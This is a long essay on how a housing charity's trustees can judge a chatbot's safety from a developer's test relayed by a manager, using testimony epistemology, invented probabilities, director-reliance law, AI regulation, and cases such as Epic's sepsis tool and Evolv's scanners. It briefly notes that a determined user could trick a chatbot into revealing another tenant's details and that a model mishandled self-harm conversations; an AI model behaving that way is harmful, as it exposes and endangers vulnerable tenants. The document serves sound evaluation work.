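Omissions are probably a bigger worry for the trustees than outright lies. The second premise requires the report to be full as well as sincere, but Fricker's definition of trustworthiness doesn't cover fullness because it applies to one statement at a time. The developer could have been sincere and competent in every sentence it published about the 300 messages and still have left out a poor result on whole conversations.

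A large company can also publish a misleading safety report without anybody intending to mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a United Nations commission that publishes a report on population trends. One member may have evidence about North America, another about Central America and a third about South America. Nobody has evidence for the combined claim until the report comes out. Employees writing a 300-page system card divide the work in a similar way. Each could write an honest chapter without noticing that the chapters together are too optimistic.

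The trustees can therefore reasonably believe the result that the developer stated. They shouldn't assume that it had nothing worse to report.

### Two boards and one memo

The third premise is about the relay. One of Lackey's examples suggests that a manager doesn't always need to understand safety tests, or even believe their results, to report them reliably. In the example, a creationist teacher, following the textbooks, tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she doesn't believe it. Lackey argues that the pupils can still learn this from her. Likewise, a manager who thinks that all AI is nonsense could accurately copy the developer's result into a memo.

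However, choosing what to copy is harder than copying it. Whoever wrote the textbook had already decided what fourth-graders need to know, but nobody has decided which of a system card's 300 pages a housing charity needs. The manager has to choose, and needs at least a little guidance about what to look for.

Suppose two housing charities are considering the same chatbot, and their managers send their boards identical, accurate memos. One manager read the system card carefully and would have reported unsafe answers if the developer had found any. The other had already decided to buy the chatbot and would have written the same memo even if the developer had found 40 unsafe answers.

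Only the careful manager's board has learned something about the test. Everything in the careless manager's memo was true, but that manager's board would have received the same memo whatever had happened.

Goldman proves a closely related point about second opinions. Suppose that X believes a claim *H*, and that Y then agrees with X. Together, their opinions support *H* to the degree given by this ratio:

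P(X believes *H* | *H* is true) × P(Y agrees | X believes *H*, and *H* is true)

divided by

P(X believes *H* | *H* is false) × P(Y agrees | X believes *H*, and *H* is false)

If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, Y's agreement adds no evidence beyond X's own opinion. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. For example, a thousand followers who believe whatever their guru says add no support to the guru's opinion, even if the guru is usually right.

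The vendor that repeats the developer's result is also a non-discriminating reflector, and so is a trade magazine that repeats the vendor. A trustee who has seen the same result in three places has still seen the result of only one test. The careful manager gives her board the developer's evidence, which helps because the board hasn't read the card. She adds nothing for somebody who has. The careless manager's memo doesn't depend on the developer's evidence, so nobody can get that evidence from it.

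Philosophers disagree about the case where both boards have equally good reasons to think their manager is careful. Sanford Goldberg compares two versions of a story in which Fred, who is normally reliable, tells Wilma where a friend has been all day. In the first version Fred knows. In the second he makes it up and happens to be right. Wilma is equally sensible in both, but Goldberg thinks she gains knowledge only in the first, so something other than her own conduct must matter. Critics of the view that justification depends on the speaker's reliability describe a driver who hears two traffic reports, one from a reliable person and one from an unreliable one, and can't tell which is which. It seems odd to say that the driver is justified in believing only one of the reports.

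Both sides are partly right about the charities. The careless manager's board has done nothing wrong, but it is right about the test only by luck. It could do better by asking the manager what would have been in the memo if the developer had found six unsafe answers, or by checking whether this manager has ever reported bad news about something they wanted to buy. The board should also consider whether it approves every proposal its manager makes. If it does, it has much the same problem as Quinn in another of Lackey's examples. Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said, even with overwhelming evidence that Kevin was lying. Lackey argues that Quinn doesn't gain knowledge from Kevin even when Kevin tells him the truth.

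### Who knows what about the chatbot

The fourth premise is that the developer tested something close to what the organisation will use. No tested configuration will exactly match the one in use, so the premise requires only that the two not differ in ways that matter. The charity already knows of two such differences, the vendor's added instructions and the length of tenants' conversations, and Fable 5's results show that both can matter a great deal. The trustees therefore have no good reason to accept this premise, however competent the developer and however careful the manager.

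Non-expert organisations might feel that they should leave questions about AI safety to the experts. Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's word should replace a listener's other reasons for believing something, rather than be added to them. Her critics object that on this view a person could be justified in believing a normally reliable pastor who said that women are inferior to men.

Even if Zagzebski is right, the trustees would need an authority on the question they face. The developer is an authority on its own test but knows nothing about the charity's tenants. It takes an expert to judge whether a difference between the tenants' messages and the test messages is likely to affect the answers, but only the charity can say how the messages differ. If the trustees defer to the developer and set aside what they know about their tenants, nobody will have considered that knowledge.

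### Some invented probabilities

The trustees can estimate how much the memo should change their minds. The inputs below are invented, and real trustees would have to guess at theirs.

A chatbot is *adequate* here if it handles distressed tenants well enough for the trustees to want it. Suppose 80% of chatbots like this one are adequate, and the developer reports a pass for 95% of the adequate ones and 50% of the inadequate ones. The 50% figure is high because a test of single messages on a different configuration would miss many of the faults that make a chatbot inadequate.

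Out of 1,000 such chatbots, 800 would be adequate and 200 inadequate. The developer would report a pass for 760 of the adequate ones and 100 of the inadequate ones. A trustee who heard directly from the developer that the chatbot had passed should therefore be 88% confident (760/860) that it is adequate.

But the trustees hear the result from the manager. Suppose the manager reports "passed" 98% of the time after a pass and 40% of the time otherwise, perhaps because they misread the result or are reluctant to deliver bad news. The manager would then report that 761 of the adequate chatbots and 138 of the inadequate ones had passed, so the trustees should be 761/899, or 85%, confident that a chatbot reported as passing is adequate.

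Finally, suppose that somebody with no stake in the sale tests the finished chatbot, using a check that passes 90% of adequate chatbots and 10% of inadequate ones. It would pass 720 of the 800 adequate chatbots and 20 of the 200 inadequate ones. On its own, a pass would justify 97% confidence that the chatbot is adequate.

| What the trustees learn | Chance of this if adequate | Chance of this if inadequate | Confidence that the chatbot is adequate |
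| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | | | 80% |
| The developer reports a pass | 95% | 50% | 88% |
| The manager reports a pass | 95% | 69% | 85% |
| The independent check reports a pass | 90% | 10% | 97% |

The memo raises the trustees' confidence by only five points. Most of the 85% comes from their starting assumption that four chatbots in five are adequate, for which they may have no evidence. If they had started at 50%, the memo would have raised their confidence to 58% and the independent check to 90%.

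The manager's errors also matter more than the table suggests. If the trustees heard about the independent check only through this manager, who reports 40% of failures as "passed", their confidence would be 89% instead of 97%. A charity that pays for an excellent test but hears the result from an unreliable go-between has wasted most of its money, and would do better to have the tester write to the trustees directly.

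By the same calculation, the careful manager's board should be 88% confident if she never misreports a result. The careless manager's board should stay at 80%, because that manager would report a pass for all 1,000 chatbots. A board that thinks it is equally likely to have either kind of manager should be about 84% confident.

If the manager reports a pass and the model also passes the independent check, the trustees' confidence rises to 98%, only slightly higher than with the check alone. Even this small gain assumes that the two make their mistakes independently. If the outside tester had sent the same 300 messages to the same model, its test would miss the same kinds of problems as the developer's, and a second pass would add much less.

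### Deciding what risk is acceptable

These calculations don't show that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is the fifth premise. It might seem reasonable for the trustees to defer to the developer on this too, since it knows more about AI risks than they do and sets limits for its own models.

But the developer's expertise is in how often and in what ways its model fails. Whether 20 unsafe answers a year would be acceptable in exchange for quicker replies about repairs depends on how much the replies help tenants, how badly an unsafe answer could hurt someone, and what those tenants would do without the chatbot. These are partly questions about what the charity values. Hardwig expressly limits his defence of deferring to experts to claims for which there is evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a friend can uncontroversially give you grounds for believing that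 a taco truck is open, but it is far less clear whether the friend's word can justify you in believing that eating meat is wrong. A developer's statement that a risk is acceptable is partly a moral claim, like the one about eating meat, and the developer made it with its own business in mind.

Whether the trustees should buy the chatbot depends partly on how they weigh the good an adequate one would do against the harm an inadequate one would do. As a rough calculation, buying is worthwhile on average only if the harm is smaller than the good multiplied by the odds that the chatbot is adequate. At 85% confidence, the harm must be less than about 5.7 times the good, and at 97%, less than about 32 times.

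Trustees who think the harm from an inadequate chatbot would be ten times the benefit of an adequate one should therefore reject it on the memo alone and accept it after the independent check. Trustees who think the harm would be only three times the benefit could approve it without any test, since their starting odds were 4 to 1. Even if both groups agree about every fact in the system card, the developer can't settle their disagreement, and a better test can do so only if it puts the odds on the same side of both groups' limits.

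The calculation treats the charity as one person weighing its own gains and losses, but the staff would get much of the benefit from a shorter phone queue, while a tenant who received bad advice about self-harm would bear the worst of the harm. The law may also limit how much risk the trustees can accept on a tenant's behalf. Within any such limits, the trustees have to choose the ratio themselves, and they could start by asking some tenants what they would accept.

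## What care a non-expert organisation owes and can take

Courts and legislators have often had to decide when board members may act on a report they couldn't have written or checked themselves. Most of the resulting law concerns company directors, and charity trustees' duties vary by country. But the charity's trustees have the same problem, and the legal tests are easier to apply than the philosophical ones.

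### When directors may rely on a report

In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, section 141(e) of the *General Corporation Law* fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's own officers and employees. They may also rely on an outsider if they reasonably believe the subject is within that person's expertise, and if the company chose the person with reasonable care. By default, the section also applies to nonprofits incorporated in Delaware.

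Delaware directors don't have to make their own inquiries into an expert's report, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) points out, whereas Australian directors do. But Delaware's Supreme Court set limits on directors' reliance on reports in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Trans Union's directors had agreed to sell the company after a two-hour meeting, mainly on the strength of a 20-minute talk by its chief executive and without a study of what the company was worth. The court found them grossly negligent. It held that a report protects directors only if it is pertinent to their decision, and that they must place "good faith, not blind, reliance" on it.

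The manager's statement that the model "passed its safety tests" might well fail that requirement, because it isn't about the chatbot the trustees are voting on.

The best-known ruling against directors who relied on others is the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011). The 2007 annual reports of Centro, a property group, classified about $2 billion of short-term debts as long-term and left out guarantees worth US$1.75 billion. Managers had assured the directors that the accounts were in order, and the auditors had cleared the accounts. An experienced auditor testified that it would be "rare indeed" for non-executive directors to notice such an error.

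Justice Middleton nevertheless found that all seven directors had failed in their duty of care, though he considered them intelligent, experienced and conscientious. They knew about the debts and guarantees, or should have known, and needed only basic accounting to see that the reports were wrong. (The court later imposed no fines on the non-executive directors.)

Middleton accepted that directors may rely on others unless they know, or with ordinary care should know, of facts that make that reliance unreasonable. These directors had failed to compare the reports with what they already knew about their company, and he stressed that the case was not about data outside their knowledge. He didn't expect them to check every figure or master accounting standards.

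By that reasoning, the charity's trustees wouldn't have to re-mark the developer's 300 answers. But they know how their tenants write, so they could be expected to notice that a test of single English messages leaves out most of the ways they write. They couldn't plead ignorance of technology either. Middleton cited an earlier case in which a court refused to lower the standard for a director who had left school at 14 and worked mostly as a market gardener.

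The comparison with Centro has limits, because Australian law specifically requires directors to approve financial statements and doesn't single out buying a chatbot in the same way. Centro's directors argued that the debts had been lost in an enormous pack of board papers. Clayton Utz's *What does the Centro case mean for directors?* quotes the court's reply that a board can control the information it receives. The court allowed that volume might be an excuse with less significant documents. For a housing charity, a 300-page system card is probably a less significant document, so trustees might be excused for not reading all of it, but they could still ask someone for the page on self-harm.

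These rules protect directors personally but do little for the organisation. Trowers & Hamlins, a UK law firm, warned in January 2026 that buyers remain responsible under equality, data protection and consumer law for AI systems they didn't build. Similarly, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. Government testing doesn't shift the responsibility either. According to Raconteur, a business publication, the UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models but does not assess how a particular buyer uses them. If a tenant came to harm, the trustees might have a good defence, but the charity might still have to pay compensation.

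### Deployers' duties in the EU

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act puts duties directly on deployers, but only on those that use *high-risk* systems. These include systems for certain listed purposes, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. A deployer of such a system must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
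- assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if it seems to pose a risk;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
- tell workers before using the system in their workplace, and tell people when a system for a listed purpose helps to make decisions about them.

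These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

A chatbot that answers tenants' questions about repairs is probably not high-risk, even if some tenants are distressed. It might become high-risk if the charity also used it to decide who qualified for help with housing costs. Even then, Article 26 would not oblige the charity to repeat anyone's tests. The provider's instructions are the deployer's main guide, and a charity could follow them faithfully without finding out how the system treats its own tenants. A non-expert deployer would probably struggle most with the duty to appoint a competent overseer.

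### What American supervisors ask of banks

American bank supervisors have thought about purchased models for longer than most regulators. In April 2026 three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies acknowledge that vendors may keep their code, data and methods secret, but still consider validating a vendor's model an important part of managing its risk. A bank can validate the model itself or pay an outsider to do it. The agencies advise banks to learn how the model was designed and how well it performs, and to keep comparing its outputs with real outcomes.

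They also want *effective challenge*, their term for criticism from people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed. The charity's manager has the standing but lacks the expertise and independence.

The guidance would be of limited use to a small bank that wants a chatbot. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They also left out generative AI, the kind that writes text, because it is new and changing quickly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, announced a plan to ask banks about their use of generative AI in its notice *Model Risk Management* (2026).

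The same agency, the OCC, partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. ("Super intelligence" is the federal government's current name for AI.) The framework creates no new requirements, but it gives banks an idea of what examiners may ask. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that the agency doubts whether ordinary vendor checks are enough, since an existing supplier may add AI features or change the underlying model without changing its contract. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that validating a system once may not be enough if its behaviour changes with updates, instructions or a third party's modifications.

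State examiners may ask smaller banks similar questions. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. If an urgent need makes this impossible, the agencies' April guidance advises telling the people affected about the model's limits, and restricting its use or watching it more closely. The charity could do the same at little cost if it can't test its chatbot thoroughly.

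### When a hospital checked its vendor's figures

Epic Systems, which makes health-record software, sold American hospitals a tool that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the tool on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

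The researchers measured how often Epic's sepsis tool gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. A coin toss would get this right 50% of the time. Epic had reported figures between 76% and 83%, but in Michigan the figure was 63%. At the alert threshold they examined, the tool raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight alerts was for a patient who developed sepsis.

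Epic's figures may have been accurate. They came from patients at other hospitals, and part of the gap probably comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to adjust the tool before using it, which is a good reason to test it locally. Epic has since revised the tool, so the Michigan figures don't apply to the current version. But hospitals that relied only on Epic's figures would not have known how the tool performed on their own patients.

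Many hospitals still don't test the predictive models they use. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025). About 65% used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested for bias. In the following year's survey, according to the US health department, roughly four in five of the hospitals that used predictive AI had evaluated its accuracy. These figures are self-reported, and an "evaluation" could range from a careful study to a quick look.

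Nong and colleagues also found that hospitals were more likely to test locally if they had healthy finances or belonged to a larger system. Organisations with the least money and expertise therefore depend most on the vendor's figures, and a housing charity has less of both than almost any hospital.

### A test the charity could run

A hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, so it can compare the tool's scores with the facts. The charity has no such record of right answers and must write its own. It could test the finished chatbot like this:

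1. Staff who answer the phones collect 200 questions typical of the tenants, without names and with the spelling mistakes left in. They take 150 from everyday calls. In the other 50 the tenant is distressed, and in some of these mentions self-harm.
2. Before anybody sees an answer, they write down what a good answer to each question must include and must not include. For an eviction notice, it might have to give the number of a free advice service, and must not tell the tenant to leave by the date on the notice. A refusal to answer counts as a failure if the tenant needed help.
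3. The trustees set the pass mark, for example no dangerous answers and at most ten unhelpful ones.
4. Someone who didn't choose the product puts the questions to the chatbot, set up exactly as tenants would use it, and saves the answers with the date and version. The vendor doesn't see the questions beforehand.
5. Two members of staff mark all the answers without consulting each other. Someone who knows the subject, such as a crisis counsellor or a housing adviser, settles any disagreements.

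The charity needs to write the criteria before anyone reads the chatbot's answers. Chatbots write fluently, and a marker who hasn't yet decided what would be acceptable may accept any confident answer. The operations manager shouldn't be one of the markers, because they have spent weeks on the purchase.

Comparing two markers' results also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. For example, one marker might find eight failures and the other six, with four found by both. The second marker caught four of the first marker's eight, or half. If the second marker catches about half of all failures, then the six it found suggest a total of about 12. Together the markers found ten, so they probably missed about two. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The method assumes that all failures are equally easy to spot, so it can't reveal a kind of failure that neither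 marker would recognise.

#### How much a clean result would show

By the rule of three, finding no failures in 200 answers still leaves open a failure rate of about 1.5%. With a few failures, the limit is higher:

| Failures in 200 answers | Failure rate in the test | Highest rate not ruled out (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 5.2% |

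These limits apply only when questions come in the same mixture as in the test. The charity has only 50 answers to distressed tenants, so even if all of them are good, the failure rate for this group could still be as high as about 6%. That would mean up to about 120 bad answers in 2,000 messages that raise self-harm, compared with up to 20 under the developer's clean result.

On sample size alone, the developer's test is the better one, but the charity would be testing the product its tenants will use.

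A small test is also enough to find a large problem. If the chatbot mishandled one distressed message in ten, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Whole conversations take longer to test, but the charity would need only a few. Without the claude.ai instructions, Claude Fable 5 went wrong in 42% of simulated conversations about self-harm. If the charity's chatbot were that bad, and staff played distressed tenants in ten full conversations, the chance of all ten going well would be 0.58^10, or about 0.4%. Staff might not recognise bad advice, so a crisis counsellor should read these ten conversations.

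#### A limited pilot

If the chatbot passes, the charity could offer it to a tenth of its tenants for four weeks, during office hours only. Those tenants would know it is a trial and could still phone. Staff would read every conversation the same day. If the chatbot gave a dangerous answer, the charity would switch it off until the vendor had explained and fixed the fault.

In a four-week pilot with a tenth of the tenants, about 15 messages might raise self-harm, probably fewer with the chatbot closed at night. Even if the chatbot answered all 15 well, its failure rate could still be as high as 18%, so the pilot can't establish that it is safe for distressed tenants. The pilot is more useful for finding out what tenants type, which may be quite different from what the staff imagined. The charity can then add the unexpected messages to its 200 questions.

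#### What the test would miss

Neither the test nor the pilot would reliably detect a failure that occurs once in 500 messages, though over a year such a failure could harm several people. The markers may also miss an error because they hold the same mistaken belief, for instance about how much notice a landlord must give. If all the questions are in English, the results won't show how well the chatbot answers tenants who write in Polish or Arabic. Ordinary questions from staff won't show whether a determined user could trick the chatbot into revealing another tenant's details.

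The results also go out of date when the vendor changes its instructions or moves to a newer model. The charity should ask for a contract that requires notice of such changes, as Trowers & Hamlins recommend, and ask the same 200 questions again after each change. Repeating the test takes less work because the questions and criteria already exist.

### What the trustees should ask the manager

The trustees can question the memo without waiting for a test of their own. They would find most of its gaps by asking six questions, which the manager can answer from the system card and a phone call to the vendor.

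| Question | What goes wrong if nobody asks | What the charity's manager could answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which version did they test, and is it the one we would use? | Trustees credit the chatbot with the results of a different configuration | The developer's model, without the vendor's instructions and filters |
| What did they test it on? | A narrow test passes for a general one | Single messages about self-harm, in English |
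| How many trials were there? | "No unsafe answers" sounds like "never" | 300, which leaves open a failure rate of 1% |
| Who ran the test and marked the answers? | A seller's claim passes for an independent finding | The developer ran it. We don't know who or what marked the answers. |
| What failed? | Bad results drop out on the way to the board | Nothing in this test. We have asked whether there were others. |
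| What did nobody test? | Trustees take silence for a good result | The finished chatbot, and whole conversations, as far as we know |

A manager who answers "I don't know" is giving the trustees useful information, and they should thank the manager for it. If they seem irritated, they will probably hear fewer such answers next time. The minutes should record the vote, the manager's answers, and any questions nobody could answer.

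The last question is the hardest for a manager without technical knowledge, because no document lists everything its author left out. The trustees can help by describing a bad night for one of their tenants and asking whether anybody has tested the chatbot on a situation like it.

A board that asks these questions would also be in a better legal position, because it could show that it had not relied on the memo blindly. That shouldn't be its only reason for asking, because the questions don't protect tenants if the trustees file the answers and approve the purchase regardless.

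### Whether small organisations can afford this

Some methods are beyond a small charity. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* proposes that supplier and customer complete a detailed system card together, with evidence on performance, security, ethics and law. The institute acknowledges that this takes expertise in several disciplines and a lot of staff time, and that suppliers may be reluctant to share what they know. A charity with 40 staff could hardly attempt this if security agencies find it demanding.

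The 200-question test takes much less work, at 40 hours, or about one person's working week. That allows five minutes to write each question and its criteria, one minute to run it and three minutes for each of two markers. The ten conversations and the pilot take additional time, and the counsellor may charge a fee. This is a real burden for a charity, but a modest one compared with the weeks the manager has already spent looking for a product.

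Several charities could also share the work. If ten housing charities were considering the same chatbot, each could contribute 20 questions and mark the answers, which would take each charity about four hours. Or each could contribute 200 questions, including 50 from distressed tenants. If the chatbot gave no bad answers to the resulting 500 distressed messages, the charities could rule out a failure rate above about 0.6% on such messages, or 12 bad answers in 2,000, compared with about 6% if only 50 were tested.

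Buyers who act together also have more influence over vendors. Trowers & Hamlins note that small firms often lack the bargaining power to negotiate their own terms, and suggest that trade associations may offer template clauses. Public bodies in the GovAI Coalition have got vendors to fill in a common form, though the completed forms contained few performance figures. American bank regulators' 2026 proposal on managing suppliers, open for comment until 16 November, also covers the use of consortia, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*.

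Sharing has drawbacks. The chatbot must be set up the same way for every charity, or one charity's results won't apply to the others. A charity whose tenants mostly speak Somali would learn little from nine whose tenants write in English. If all ten rely on the same 200 questions, they will all miss the same problems. Each may also wait for another to organise the test, so an existing body, such as a federation of housing charities, probably needs to run it.

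A charity that can't manage even a shared test can reduce the risk by using the chatbot for less. It could limit the chatbot to questions about repairs and opening hours, and ask the vendor to set it up to pass anyone who seems distressed straight to a member of staff, or to a crisis line at night. This would shorten the phone queue by less than the manager hoped, but ten staff members could test the handover in an afternoon by typing the kinds of things that worried tenants type.

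## Independent checks on developers' tests

The charity's staff can put 200 questions to the chatbot, but they can't find out whether the developer ran its own test properly, or whether it also ran a worse one and kept quiet. That takes *verification*, a check of a developer's claim by someone who doesn't depend on the developer's word for it. Companies use "independently tested" for several quite different checks:

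| Check | What the checker does | What it might find for the charity | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review | Reads the developer's report and asks whether the evidence supports the conclusion | 300 single messages can't support a claim about whole conversations | A wrong number in the report |
| Repetition | Runs the test again | The model gave unsafe answers that the developer's grader passed | Anything the original test left out |
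| Audit | Examines the company's records, systems and staff | The developer had a poor result on conversations and didn't publish it | Faults in the vendor's product |
| Certification | Compares a product or company with a written standard | The chatbot passes distressed tenants to a person, if the standard requires that | Anything the standard omits, and later changes |

A review is usually the cheapest check, but it verifies the results only partly because the reviewer still takes the numbers from the developer. Repeating the test would catch a wrong number. The developer's number is probably right, though, so a second tester would help the charity more by trying the finished chatbot.

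### What makes a check independent

A tester can be a separate organisation and still depend on the developer, so it matters who pays the tester, chooses the tests, decides what the tester may see, and controls what the public reads.

A tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee for the current one is fixed. A vendor that chooses the tests can pick ones it expects to pass. A tester who sees only what a developer hands over can't know what is missing.

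A vendor that controls which test results are published can mislead readers even if every tester is honest. Suppose an inadequate chatbot has a 30% chance of passing any one test. If its vendor commissions five separate tests and can withhold the failures, it has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of getting at least one pass to advertise.

Some reviews meet none of the four criteria. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains a short section in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Claude may find real mistakes, but its review is an internal check.

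### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells scanners that use AI to pick out weapons as people walk through with their phones and bags. In March 2022 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, published a report that gave the scanner 2.84 out of 3. Evolv advertised the report as validation by a "trusted, fully independent third party".

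NCS4 had also written a longer, private report. IPVM, a firm that researches security equipment, obtained it through a public records request. The university released it by mistake, according to NBC Chicago. IPVM shared it with the BBC, whose article *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reported that the scanner had scored 1.3 out of 3 for detecting large knives and missed them in 42% of 24 walk-throughs.

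That is 10 misses in 24, which fits the 58% detection rate NBC Chicago reports. IPVM puts detection at 53% for all the knives tested, perhaps because it counted differently. With so few trials, the true miss rate could be from about 25% to 61%, and even the lower figure would worry a head teacher.

The public score could be so high because NCS4 averaged the knife result with other results. It made eight assessments of how well the scanner detected weapons made of iron or steel, and published only their average, 2.7. If all eight counted equally, the seven that didn't involve knives averaged about 2.9. The overall score of 2.84 also included marks that were easy to earn. According to IPVM, an icon that warns of a lost connection counted as much as the ability to detect knives.

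Over 1,000 pages of documents underlie IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, which makes serious allegations about how the two organisations produced the report:

| | What IPVM alleges | What NCS4 or Evolv replied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who paid? | Evolv did. A draft agreement names it as sponsor, and two sources estimated the price at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two lunches listed at $10,000 each. | NCS4 describes the exercise as a service it offers to companies. |
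| Who chose the tests? | Evolv drafted the criteria and sent the final version a day before the test. | NCS4 says that companies approve the criteria and take an active part. |
| Who controlled publication? | Evolv's executives worked through at least 14 drafts and removed more than half the pages. | NCS4 says that Evolv only gave feedback, and that the evaluators approved any changes to their comments. |

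Access depended on Evolv too. It let NCS4 test the scanner after refusing IPVM.

The replies don't fully answer the allegations. Evolv said it never asked for changes to the scores, but IPVM cites an email, sent a day before publication, in which Evolv's marketing chief asked whether NCS4 could delete one. NCS4 kept that score. NCS4 said its reports record observations and don't validate a product's capabilities. If so, Evolv should not have called this report validation.

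Evolv also argued that publishing a scanner's weaknesses would show people how to get past it. This argument has some merit, and the BBC withheld the types of knife that got through. But Evolv could have told schools how often the scanner missed knives without saying which types it missed, and the private report recommended "full transparency to potential customers". Evolv said that customers could read that report if they signed a confidentiality agreement, but they would first have to know that it existed.

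#### The schools that bought them

BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* reports that the school board in Utica, New York, bought Evolv's scanners for 13 schools in March 2022. NCS4 published its report late that month, so the board probably didn't rely on it. On 31 October a student brought a knife into Proctor High School and stabbed another student several times. A source who had seen the security footage told the BBC that the attacker had walked through the scanners.

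The district put ten metal detectors in that school but kept the scanners in the other 12. Its superintendent said it couldn't afford to replace a system that had cost $3.7 million. He said staff later found three more knives on students in those schools, each time because somebody had reported them. Evolv didn't answer the BBC's questions about what it had told schools.

In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, took action against Evolv, alleging that it had made false claims about its scanners, which were in over 800 schools. A separate charge concerned the NCS4 report. As Ferguson (2024) summarises it in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Evolv had not disclosed that it helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative information, and sponsored lunches at NCS4's conferences. His summary doesn't mention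 payment for the test itself, so the allegation of payment rests on IPVM's documents.

Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, two months after Pieces Technologies settled in Texas. According to PYMNTS's *FTC: Evolv Oversold Abilities of AI-Powered Weapon Detector*, Evolv was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". That is hard to reconcile with the complaint, which alleged that the scanner failed to reliably detect guns and knives at average settings.

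The court's order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about test results without competent and reliable evidence. It also let some schools cancel contracts signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023. Utica's board bought its scanners in March 2022, which may have been a few weeks too early to qualify.

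The order excluded schools that had bought 15 or more scanners, had added more after using their first ones for over 45 days, or had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying. The FTC presumably reasoned that a school that had tried the scanners itself hadn't depended on Evolv's marketing. Buyers that run pilots should therefore take them seriously, because having run one may make it harder to claim later that the vendor misled them.

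Sales continued despite public scrutiny. According to Government Technology, Baltimore's school system signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract in 2024 while the FTC was still investigating.

### Auditors who didn't depend on the factory

Evolv is a single case, and most of the evidence about NCS4 comes from one firm. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much stronger evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the checker.

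Gujarat required certain polluting factories to have outside auditors measure their emissions. Each factory picked and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to try something else, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their experiment lasted two years and covered 473 factories. About half kept the old arrangement. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

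- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements, which they called *back-checks*.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old arrangement, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, though the true figures were usually higher. Under the new one, they were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. The factories also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the true figures.

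Because the changes were made together, the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have little effect if nobody repeated a measurement.

The invented probabilities from the trustees' calculation give some idea of how much an 80% reduction can matter. In that example, a tester with no stake in the sale passed 10% of inadequate chatbots, and a pass justified 97% confidence. Suppose the same tester would have passed 50% of them if chosen and paid by the vendor, so that the drop to 10% is an 80% reduction. A pass from the vendor's tester would justify only 88% confidence (720/820), no more than the developer's own report did.

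A federation of housing charities could borrow most of this design. Vendors would pay into a fund, the federation would assign testers at random, and a second tester would re-mark a tenth of the conversations. These back-checks would be less decisive than in Gujarat, where a pollutant's concentration could be compared with a legal limit, because two good crisis counsellors may disagree about whether an answer was safe.

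Official auditors sometimes go further, and the US Government Accountability Office has used covert tests to check whether federal controls work in practice.

### Four levels of assurance

Auditing a whole AI company is much harder than measuring what comes out of a chimney. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of audit, so that readers can tell how much confidence each one justifies:

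| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could catch | What they could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
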